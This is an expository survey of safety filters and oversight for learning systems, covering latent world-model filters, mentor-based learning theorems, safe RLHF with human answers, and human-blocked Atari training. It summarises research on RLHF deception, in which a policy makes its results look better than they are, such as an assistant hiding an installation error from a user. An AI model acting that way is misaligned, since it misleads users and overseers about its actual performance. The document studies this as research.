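The researchers recorded 180 runs in which a person moved the arm up and down by remote control. Software labelled a moment unsafe when the wax's brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to about 77°C. The researchers used these labels to train both the filter with infrared and the one with only the colour camera. In the tests, the robot's own plan was to hold the pan over the hotplate, so only the filter could keep the wax from overheating.

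Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, usually just before the limit. The camera-only filter failed to lift it 85 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is 4 to 39 per cent, so chance does not explain the difference, even with so few trials.

The camera-only filter intervened in time, at an average brightness of 0.59, well below the limit, but then took the wrong action. Its world model predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, so the filter never learned to lift it. Someone who tested only the classifier would probably have approved the filter, because on held-out recordings the classifier passed almost no unsafe moments as safe, though it wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of the safe ones.

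The same researchers found a stranger version of this failure in simulation. A vehicle starts on a hot plate and must drive off before it burns, but colour images show the burn only after it has left the plate. The filter trained on colour images alone keeps the vehicle on the plate, where no image shows a failure, while it overheats. When trained on infrared images as well, the filter makes the vehicle accelerate off the plate.

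### Hazards hidden now and hazards hidden until later

Kim and colleagues call the problem with the wax an estimation gap, because the current observation does not reveal a quantity that determines whether the robot is safe now. In a prediction gap, the failure is obvious once it happens, but earlier observations do not show that it is coming.

One example of a prediction gap is a robot that pours rice from an opaque bottle. A camera can show rice on the table, but a full bottle and an empty one look the same until the rice comes out. A touch sensor gives the robot some information about the contents. A filter runs each planned sequence of actions, about one second long, through a world model and blocks it if the highest predicted probability of a spill reaches a threshold. Over 50 trials, the camera-only model predicted that a spill was unlikely for more than half of the sequences that caused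 one.

To find out beforehand whether a sensor is good enough, the researchers propose measuring mutual information, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the difference between them by H(Y) gives a score from 0, if the observation provides no information about the label, to 1, if it fully determines the label. For the wax, the colour camera scored 0.221 and infrared scored 0.801.

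Plain accuracy makes the camera look much better than it is. A classifier working from single colour images labelled 87 per cent of moments correctly, against 97 per cent with infrared. But only about one moment in ten was unsafe in the held-back recordings, so a classifier that called everything safe would be right about 90 per cent of the time and prevent nothing. A warning light could come on in a fifth of all moments, half of them unsafe, and never miss an unsafe one. The best guesses based on that light would also be right 90 per cent of the time, yet its normalised mutual information would be about 0.57, against 0 for the classifier that calls everything safe. The camera also did poorly on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe moments, scoring 0.626 where blind guessing would get 0.5.

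The wax scores are rough because they come from four test recordings. They are also lower bounds, because the researchers estimate H(Y|X) from a trained classifier's errors, and a better classifier might extract more information from the same images. The comparison also favors infrared, because the labels came from the infrared images.

### Two repairs and what they cost

For the wax, Kim and colleagues used infrared only during training. The encoder received only colour images, but the world model had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The colour images contained no more information about safety than before (the normalised mutual information was 0.15), but the model predicted more accurately how actions change the temperature, so it no longer predicted that lifting would overheat the wax. It still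 could not determine how hot the wax was. The filter lifted the pan earlier, and at more widely varying temperatures, than the filter that had infrared input, so a robot that had to melt the wax would often stop too soon.

For the rice, they recalibrated the threshold using the spill probabilities the model had given to recorded sequences that ended in a spill. They set it so that at most 12 per cent of new spill-causing sequences should pass. This is the conformal technique from the blood-pressure example, and it requires the new sequences to resemble the recorded ones. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch but 0.02 for the camera-only model, which therefore blocked almost every sequence with even a slight predicted risk. The camera-only model allowed only 18 per cent of harmless pours from an empty bottle, compared with 60 per cent for the model with touch.

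### How often latent filters refuse safe actions

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, systematically examine how much these filters refuse safe actions. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell holds nine safe actions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to stop the unsafe one. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells. They prove that a filter of this kind must refuse at least that share of safe actions to accept none of the recorded unsafe ones.

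They tested three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while it brakes afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random pushes, and the researchers calibrated every filter to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

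| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, all | Unsafe actions accepted, caused by the block | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| The training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

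The deployed filters do not decide cell by cell, so they can refuse fewer actions than the overlap. The table also shows that the first filter met its 2 per cent target when averaged over all unsafe actions, but accepted 15 per cent of those that were unsafe because of the block. To find out why, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The first filter separated none of these pairs and the third separated 86 per cent. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder had dropped it from the latent state.

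With no filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but it hit a wall or the block in almost half of all episodes. The third filter cut this to about 7 per cent. Most of the remaining contacts were with walls, which the other two filters avoided better.

These refusal rates depend on both the latent state and how well each classifier was trained. A classifier given the exact positions of the ball and the block had all the relevant information, yet it refused 26 per cent of safe actions at the same setting, more than the separate encoder's filter did. The results also come from one maze and one world model. The separate encoder helped because the block was visible, but no encoder can recover a temperature that the images do not contain.

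### When a safety margin is enough

A filter can sometimes allow for a hidden quantity by keeping a larger margin, but Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) show in *Latent Safety Filters* that this depends on whether the hidden quantity stays within limits. In one of their examples, a visible quantity x₁ can be read as a burner's setting and a hidden quantity x₂ as heat. Heat builds up at the rate x₁ − a·x₂, where a determines how quickly it escapes. The true safety margin is 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, but the filter uses 1 − x₁.

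With the burner at 0.5, the filter reports a margin of 0.5 indefinitely. If a is 0.8 and the heat starts no higher than 0.8, the heat never exceeds 0.8, so the true margin is at least 0.1 and an allowance of 0.4 covers the error. If a is 0.5, the heat settles at 1 and the true margin falls to 0. If no heat escapes, or if existing heat produces more heat, it grows without limit and no allowance is large enough. For the second of these cases, the paper proves that a safe run and a disastrous one can produce identical latent states and actions, so, as with the dial, no monitor that uses only latent states and actions can tell the runs apart.

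When the sensors do not show the hazard, a robot can gain only so much by checking its own predictions. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a safety filter that compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the next image. When the two differ, the filter evaluates a range of states around the prediction and acts on the worst value in that range. Cao and Bansal tested it in 480 robot runs that replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images reached the model late, the filter rescued about twice as many failing throws as the best alternative.

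An earlier paper, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), uses disagreement among several predictions as a sign of unfamiliar danger. In one of Cao and Bansal's simulations, a car entered a slippery patch and the predictions agreed but were all wrong. Comparing predictions with images caught that error because the car visibly moved too far. On the simulated hot plate, however, the colour images look just as predicted while the vehicle heats up, so such a comparison would detect no error.

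### Labels depend on what the labeller can sense

Kim and colleagues could repair the wax filter because they already knew that temperature mattered and had fitted a sensor to measure it. Temperature was a latent hazard for the colour camera, but only an uninstrumented one for the robot as a whole. Even the camera-only filter learned from infrared labels, which were better than any its own camera could have supplied, and it still failed 85 per cent of the time.

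If a person had labelled the recordings from the colour video instead, they could have marked the wax as overheated only when it looked overheated. A filter trained on those labels would at best learn to keep the wax from looking overheated. The mutual-information test would not reveal this problem, because if the label depends only on what the image shows, H(Y|X) is 0 and the colour camera gets a perfect score of 1.

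The same restriction applies when people specify a constraint with a picture. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user shows the robot an image of a situation to avoid, such as clutter swept into the wrong part of a table, and the filter keeps the robot away from situations too similar to it. The user can change the constraint without retraining the filter, but only to something an image can show.

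In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mathematically analyse this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a system learns a reward from people's comparisons of its behaviour. If people see only part of what happened, the system learns to value each run by how good they would expect it to be from what they saw. In one example, a software assistant hides the error message from a failed installation, and a user who assumes that no error means success prefers that run to an honest one. Lang and colleagues prove that, when events fully determine the observations and this training produces a policy worse than the best one, the policy makes its results look better than they are, gives up some real performance to make a good impression, or does both. The vehicle that stays on the hot plate is a similar physical case, although its labels were correct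 and only its images were incomplete.

Designers can sometimes correct for this if they know what the person could observe and how the person interprets it. In some cases the comparisons then determine the true value of every run up to a constant. In others, several accounts of what the person values fit every possible comparison equally well, so collecting more comparisons does not help. A person standing beside the hotplate might feel the heat or smell the wax, and could report what the camera does not record. Someone watching the robot's video from another room can explain that overheating is dangerous, but has no more evidence of the temperature than the robot does.

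## Proofs about learning what is unsafe by asking a person

Suppose the person beside the hotplate can always tell which action is safe. A robot that asked before every move would never overheat the wax, but the person could never leave. Theorists have worked out how few questions a learner can ask without causing a disaster, and what someone must know in advance for that to work.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that faces T situations in turn. In each one, it either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what he or she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the entire run. If the chance is 99.9 per cent in each round, the product over 1,000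 rounds is only about 37 per cent. The learner's regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

The learner never observes these probabilities, since nobody can read off how close an uneventful day came to disaster. The mentor's answers are its only safety signal. It can reuse an answer in a similar situation, however. If μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe with action a in situation x, and π(x) is the mentor's action there, then

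|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

Doing in x what the mentor did in x′ therefore adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation, and it serves the same purpose as the slope limit in SafeOpt.

### When the mentor's rule is too complicated

Even with local generalisation, the general result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, worst-case regret tends to 1 as the run gets longer. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

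The proof uses an artificial world with two possible actions, where each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there. With L = 1, the wrong action carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, falling to zero at its edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking local generalisation. The coin tosses are independent, so an answer in one section provides no information about any other.

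Suppose the run lasts a million rounds and the learner asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and in those it can only guess, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. The average risk per mistake is only 1 in 40,000, but with so many mistakes the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at best about 1 in 77,000.

A learner could solve this version by asking once in each section, so Plaut and colleagues let the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions. They also make it grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because with L = 1 and as many sections as rounds, each mistake would carry so little risk that even a learner who was always wrong would survive about 78 per cent of the time. The theorem holds even if the learner knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

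### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

The construction needs a mentor whose rule can be as irregular as a list of coin tosses. A learner can do much better if the rule comes from a known family that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which a family's rules can produce every combination of two actions. The family "lift the pan above some temperature" has VC dimension 1, because none of its rules require lifting the pan at 60°C and leaving it at 70°C.

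A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary may choose every situation, the family needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes such an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The temperature rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension when temperature can take any value, because the adversary can keep choosing the temperature in the middle of the interval where the limit might still lie.

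The algorithm keeps a weight for each rule in a finite set that approximates the family. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every rule whose action differs from the mentor's. In the other rounds, it draws a rule with probability proportional to its weight. It then searches the stored situations in which the mentor took the action that this rule proposes, and finds the one most similar to the present situation. If the two are too different, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.

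The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the check for unfamiliar situations limits the risk that each mistake adds. Over a million rounds in which one number describes each situation, the learner makes about 100 mistakes and asks about 100,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, so the total extra risk is about 1 per cent.

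In general, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Regret and the rate of questions therefore both fall to zero, but very slowly when n is large. With ten dimensions, the million rounds need about 720,000 questions by the same rough count, and the bound on regret, with the logarithmic factor included, is above 1, which is too high to rule out any level of regret.

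Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to environments where each action also determines what the learner faces next. The learner is never reset after an error, and it has to earn reward as well as avoid harm. In their example, a learner without help can only guess between two untried actions, one leading to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever.

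Some earlier definitions of regret cover only the states a learner has reached, so a learner that does as well as it can after entering Hell counts as a success. Here regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned on the mentor's own path, minus what the learner earned on its path. When the learner copies an action from a nearby state, local generalisation limits the chance that it ends up somewhere the mentor would not have. Each time it does, it loses at most the reward from the remaining rounds. The total loss is therefore at most about T times the summed extra risk, which the algorithm already keeps small.

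Regret and the number of questions now both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the dimension. For a million rounds, that means about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. The same bound applies to lost reward, so in ten dimensions the guarantee allows the learner to lose about 530,000 of a possible 1,000,000 in reward.

The learner must also measure perfectly how similar two states are. The researchers compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. The right notion of similarity may not be obvious either. If the risk of cancer jumps for spots on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not similar in the sense the theorem requires.

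*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner without a mentor. The learner can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have done. Suppose that L = 1, the run lasts 1,000 rounds, and every situation lies at distance 1,000 from the familiar ones. Committing might earn 1 each time or lose 999, so a single try could lose almost as much as the 1,000 that the learner might miss by always abstaining. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm does well in such cases. For situations drawn independently from one fixed distribution, they give a cautious algorithm whose average regret falls to zero. But this algorithm relies on a noisy reading of the reward whenever it commits, and no such reading is available when the hazard is hidden.

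### Acting where all the remaining rules agree

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) removes the need for a mentor to be on hand whenever the learner encounters something new. The paper's algorithm, SABRE, learns in episodes and queries an oracle only between them. The oracle, an idealised overseer who never makes a mistake, labels actions as safe or unsafe in states the agent has already visited.

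SABRE starts with a class of candidate safety rules and keeps those that fit every label so far, called the version space. A state is in the region of disagreement for an action if some remaining rules allow the action there and others forbid it. The agent takes an action only if all remaining rules allow it. If the true rule is in the class, correct labels never eliminate it, so every action the agent takes is safe.

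The agent can learn that an action is dangerous without taking it, by stopping where it could take the action and asking about it. One of the researchers' examples of a hazard is a staircase that a cleaning robot might roll down. Suppose each candidate rule forbids the robot to roll forward 20 cm when it is closer to the stairs than some limit. The true limit is 30 cm, and the owner has already confirmed that rolling forward is safe at 100 cm. The robot rolls to 80 cm, stops, and asks after the episode whether rolling forward another 20 cm would have been safe. The owner says yes, and gives the same answer after later episodes that end at 60 and 40 cm. The robot then rolls safely from 40 cm to 20 cm and stops, and this time the owner says no. The four answers show that the limit is between 20 and 40 cm, and the robot never rolled forward from an unsafe distance.

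To reach such places quickly, SABRE replaces the task reward with a reward for entering the region of disagreement. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, restricted to certified policies, optimises this reward. SABRE optimises the task reward only at the end. An agent that pursued the task reward from the start and asked whenever it got stuck would also be safe, but Bennett and colleagues could not bound how many questions it would need.

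Their theorem assumes that the true rule belongs to the class, that the class has a finite VC dimension, and that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe, such as standing still. It also assumes that the ordinary algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. Two further conditions limit the complexity of the problem. A small number of policies, d_Π, must between them cover the states that any safe policy visits, and the region of disagreement must shrink in step with the errors of the remaining rules, at a rate described by a coefficient d_θ. SABRE then never takes an unsafe action, and with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a policy within ε of the best safe one. The number of labels is at most of the order of

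A·H²·log(1/ε)·log(1/δ)·d_Π·d_θ²·d_VC,

where A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps in an episode and d_VC is the VC dimension. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples this number but multiplies the bound on episodes by at least 100. Late in training the robot still needs practice, but it seldom meets a state whose safety is in doubt.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated problem with four actions and five steps per episode, using a program as the oracle. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, SABRE took no unsafe actions and ended with a nearly optimal policy. It asked for labels on about 0.2 per cent of the state–action pairs it met. The same reinforcement learning algorithm without SABRE reached a similar reward after many unsafe actions. The experiment was designed to check the theory. Its safety rules were linear functions of features that the program supplied,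 so it provides no evidence that anyone could write down a suitable class of rules for a real house.

### Pessimism about what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a guarantee that covers harms nobody has described, not even as one rule in a large class. Their agent assigns probabilities to many world models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any course of action. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95 per cent. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

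Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it also has a mentor. The mentor takes over when a randomly drawn model predicts that the mentor would do clearly better than the agent, or when every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

For any event that has never happened, such as a robot pouring water into a socket, the collection contains a copy of the true world in which all reward stops permanently once the event occurs. Until then, the copy and the true world make identical predictions, so no observation so far can have made the copy less probable relative to the true world. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Pouring the water then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor.

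The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the probability that the agent gave the true world at the start, and c is the copy's starting probability as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 95 per cent guarantee needs β = 0.99995.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. Both results describe the limit of an endless run, so neither gives the number of questions the agent will ask. No computer could run the agent with a realistic collection of models, and Cohen and Hutter describe it as an idealised solution that might inspire practical approximations.

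Their result is still a reason to use a mentor who acts rather than an overseer who only watches and intervenes. They point out that a person may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if that person would never carry it out. A nurse who would never give three drugs in a certain order might not see the danger when a machine does so. The pessimistic agent avoids the sequence because it has never happened. For the same reason, the agent also avoids good events that have never happened, unless the mentor brings them about first.

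### Yes-or-no answers near the boundary

A single response cannot show whether a language model is safe, because its responses vary with the prompt and are partly random. Safe RLHF, a training method that learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm from people's judgements, has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its safety limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) prove that their training algorithms, which do not fit a reward model, converge. Algorithms of this kind apply a penalty for violating the limit and adjust it during training, so the policy may violate the limit many times before the penalty settles.

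*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy run during training to stay within the safety limits, including the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tries only to work out how to update the main policy. A policy is within a limit if its average harmlessness score is above a threshold, so it may still give some harmful responses. SABRE's guarantee is stricter because it covers every action.

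Let θ be the d adjustable numbers that define the policy, V_r(θ) its average helpfulness, and mᵢ(θ) the margin by which it clears the i-th threshold. The algorithm climbs the function

B(θ) = V_r(θ) + η·Σ log mᵢ(θ).

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier. Each constraint adds its own gradient, multiplied by η/mᵢ, to the direction of steepest ascent. With η = 0.05, the multiplier is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5 and 1 at a margin of 0.05, so the push away from the limit gets stronger as the policy approaches it.

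No instrument measures the margin, so the algorithm infers it from how often people answer "safe". Chen and colleagues assume that the probability p of this answer depends on the margin m through a known curve. For the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which turns round to give

m = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The margin is ln(0.55/0.45), or about +0.2, if 55 per cent of people answer "safe", and about −0.2 if 45 per cent do. The algorithm computes such a margin for each of many responses and averages the margins.

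Polling errors matter most near the boundary, at 50 per cent, because a small error there can change the margin's sign. If 100 people judge a response with a true rate of 55 per cent, fewer than half will answer "safe" about 13 per cent of the time. The barrier also divides by the margin, so misreading 55 per cent as 51 makes the push five times as strong as it should be, while misreading 90 as 86 makes it only about a fifth too strong. Errors matter most near the boundary even though the conversion from percentage to margin is less sensitive there. Going from 50 to 55 per cent moves the margin by 0.2, whereas going from 90 to 95 per cent moves it by 0.75.

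The algorithm therefore subtracts an allowance for error from each estimated margin and divides by the result. To estimate the gradients, it alters θ slightly in a random direction and generates one response from the old policy and one from the altered policy, using the same random numbers. People then say which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. Sharing the random numbers keeps the two responses identical until the policies choose differently, which removes much of the noise. Averaging over many directions gives an estimate accurate enough to certify a particular step.

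The length of a step is at most

α/(√(M·α) + 2b),

where α is the cautious estimate of the margin, b is an upper bound on how fast the margin changes in the chosen direction, and M limits the curvature. With b = 0.5 and M = 0.5, the longest permitted step is 0.15 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.04 at a margin of 0.05. No step can use up more than half of any margin. A separate cap, which makes sure that B increases, can shorten the step further.

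Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates, every policy the algorithm runs has a positive margin. They assume that the starting policy clears every threshold and that, near any limit, some direction improves all the tight constraints at once. The guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. With three constraints and η = 0.05, it is less than one millionth even in the most favourable case.

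To come within order ε of the best safe policy, the algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵ generated responses and ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ human answers, where d is the number of adjustable numbers. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading terms, ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁸, do not depend on d, but the other terms are larger at any realistic accuracy. When d is eight, d⁵ is 32,768, so if the constants are similar, the second term in the number of human answers is larger than the first unless ε is below 1/32,768.

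They first tested the algorithm on a synthetic problem with six states, three actions and three constraints, and compared it with the primal-dual method of Liu, Kline and Wei. They ran each method ten times, with 2,000 updates per run. The starting policy's reward was 1.44 below the best safe reward.

| Method and noise in the answers | Policies outside a limit, after updates | Worst margin of any policy run | Final shortfall in reward |
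|---|---|---|---|
| Log-barrier, low noise | 0% | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| Log-barrier, high noise | 0% | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual, low noise | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual, high noise | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

Noisier answers slowed the log-barrier method but did not make it less safe, as its designers intended. With low noise, it made up about 60 per cent of the initial shortfall, compared with 94 per cent for the method that kept crossing the limits.

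The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion parameters, but trained only eight numbers in a small added component. No people took part. Instead, two other models scored helpfulness and harm, and the researchers turned the scores into random yes-or-no answers. Over three runs of 300 updates, the log-barrier method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, and its lowest estimated margin was +0.025. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its policies had negative estimated margins, the lowest being −0.51. Training for helpfulness alone lowered the margin to about −0.9 within 60 updates.

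These are clear differences, but the experiments do not confirm the theorem. The language-model runs used δ = 0.1, so Tδ is 30 and the guaranteed probability, 1 − Tδ, is −29. The synthetic runs have the same problem. The researchers also set the curvature limit to five times the largest value they measured, and took the allowances for error from the data rather than the formulas in the proof. The lowest margin, +0.025, is smaller than the estimates' standard error of about 0.05, so one of the policies may have been slightly outside the limit.

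Each language-model run used about 157 million simulated answers, calculated from the paper's formula. People would need more than 200 working years to give that many answers at ten seconds per answer.

### What the theorems assume about the person

| Result | Safety signal | Safe start | Regularity | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe | The action of a mentor who follows one rule from a known family | None, but a mentor always on call | Similar situations allow similar actions; the family is simple | About T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in T rounds |
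| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible environments | The same | The same | Also, the mentor's actions in similar states lead to similar next states | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in T rounds |
| Bennett and colleagues, SABRE | Correct safe or unsafe labels for visited states | A policy known to be safe | The true rule is in a known class of finite VC dimension; d_Π and d_θ are finite | Grows with log(1/ε) |
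| Cohen and Hutter, pessimism | The mentor's actions, plus observed rewards | None, but a mentor always on call | The true world and the mentor's policy are among the models | The rate goes to zero; no finite count |
| Chen and colleagues, log-barrier | Many independent answers that follow a known curve | A policy that clears every threshold | Smooth changes; a way back from every limit | About ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ |

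The theorems about asking for help can still apply when the mentor makes mistakes, because they compare the learner only with the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round avoids catastrophe for 10,000 rounds only 37 per cent of the time, and a learner with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such a learner at all if no available mentor is almost always safe.

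The assumptions fail if the mentor can see a hazard that the learner cannot. For example, two roads may look identical to a car's camera, but the driver notices black ice on one and brakes only there. No rule based on the camera's images matches the driver's behavior, so the driver's rule is not in any family the learner could consider.

A single wrong "safe" label can make SABRE fail. If the owner says that the robot may roll forward from 20 cm, SABRE discards the true rule and the robot can fall down the stairs. SABRE can also fail with correct labels if the true rule is not in its class of candidate rules. Suppose a cable lies 70 cm from the stairs, but every candidate rule considers only the distance to the stairs. If the owner truthfully labels 40 cm "safe", SABRE also certifies rolling over the cable. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence on a correct class a major limitation.

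Once the mentor has caused a harmful event, the theorem gives no assurance that the pessimistic agent will avoid causing it too. The mentor only has to avoid a hazard, not recognise it, which helps with hazards that nobody has thought of. But the theorem covers only events that can be identified from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. It doesn't cover driving onto ice, for example, if an icy road and a safe one can produce identical records.

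Chen and colleagues' method averages out random mistakes but not shared ones. If one person in ten clicks "safe" without reading, a true "safe" rate of 45 per cent rises to 50.5 per cent, and the margin changes from −0.2 to +0.02. If the hazard is invisible in the text and 99 people in 100 answer "safe", the formula gives a margin of +4.6, and asking more people only increases the algorithm's confidence in that number.

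## Experiments in which a person blocks unsafe actions during training

A single wrong "safe" label can break SABRE's guarantee, and someone who watches a machine for hours will probably give one eventually. The theorems about asking for help don't cover how often this happens or what a learner infers from the mistake. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran the founding experiment on this in *Trial without Error*. They had a person block an agent's unsafe actions before they reached a video game, so that the agent could learn to play without a single catastrophe.

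They call an action catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Poor performance alone is acceptable, so a learner driver may drive very slowly but may not hit a pedestrian.

### From the overseer to the Blocker

In human intervention reinforcement learning, the agent proposes an action at each step, and a human overseer either allows it or replaces it with a safe one. When the overseer replaces an action, the agent receives a penalty instead of the game's reward. The penalty should teach the agent to stop proposing such actions. The computer stores every state and proposed action, along with whether the overseer blocked it.

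These records become the training data for a Blocker, a classifier that imitates the overseer's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, it replaces the person and checks every action from then on, however well the agent seems to behave.

The Blocker gives each action a score and blocks those above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game, because missing a dangerous action can cause a catastrophe, while blocking a safe one only prevents that move. Adjusting the threshold helps only if dangerous actions generally score higher than safe ones. If a dangerous action scores 0.2 and a safe one 0.3, no threshold can block the dangerous action and allow the safe one.

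A blocked action also has to be replaced with another. In two of the three games, a fixed rule chose the replacement. In the third, the agent had to choose again, and the Blocker always allowed the action with the lowest score so that the agent was never left without a move. If every available action was dangerous, the Blocker still allowed one of them.

### Three Atari games

An agent's death in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which events to count as catastrophic. In Pong, the paddle must not enter a strip near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, the bird must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means keeping away from the Coyote.

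Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down so they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Without oversight, an agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Oversight reduced this to zero in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but this is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

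The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. It stopped every attempt to enter the strip. This is encouraging, but a strip at the bottom of the screen is a very simple hazard.

### Why penalties alone did not work

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues also ran agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked after the human phase ended. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain in an episode. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling toward zero in any of the games.

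There were two likely explanations. The Pong agent picks its actions at random, according to probabilities that its neural network produces, so it might occasionally pick a bad one. Or it might be forgetting what it learned, because a network uses the same adjustable numbers for everything it has learned, and training on new experience can overwrite what it learned earlier. Once the agent avoids the forbidden strip, its new experience contains no penalties, so nothing reinforces what it learned until it enters the strip again.

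To separate the two, the researchers took a Pong agent trained under the Blocker and counted the catastrophes it attempted with learning on or off and with or without the random draw.

| Learning | How the agent picks an action | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| On | Random draw | 0.012 |
| On | Always the most probable action | 0.079 |
| Off | Random draw | 0.003 |
| Off | Always the most probable action | 0 |

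Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. Turning learning off cut the catastrophe rate to a quarter, and removing the randomness as well brought it to zero. Forgetting was therefore the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, so an inspector could have found it harmless at one moment and liable to repeat its mistake at another.

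This result is evidence against the claim that safe exploration reduces to specification. The Pong rule was clear, and the penalties expressed it correctly. The penalised agent still broke the rule because it did not retain what the penalties had taught it, whereas checking every action made the difference.

### A position the Blocker did not recognise

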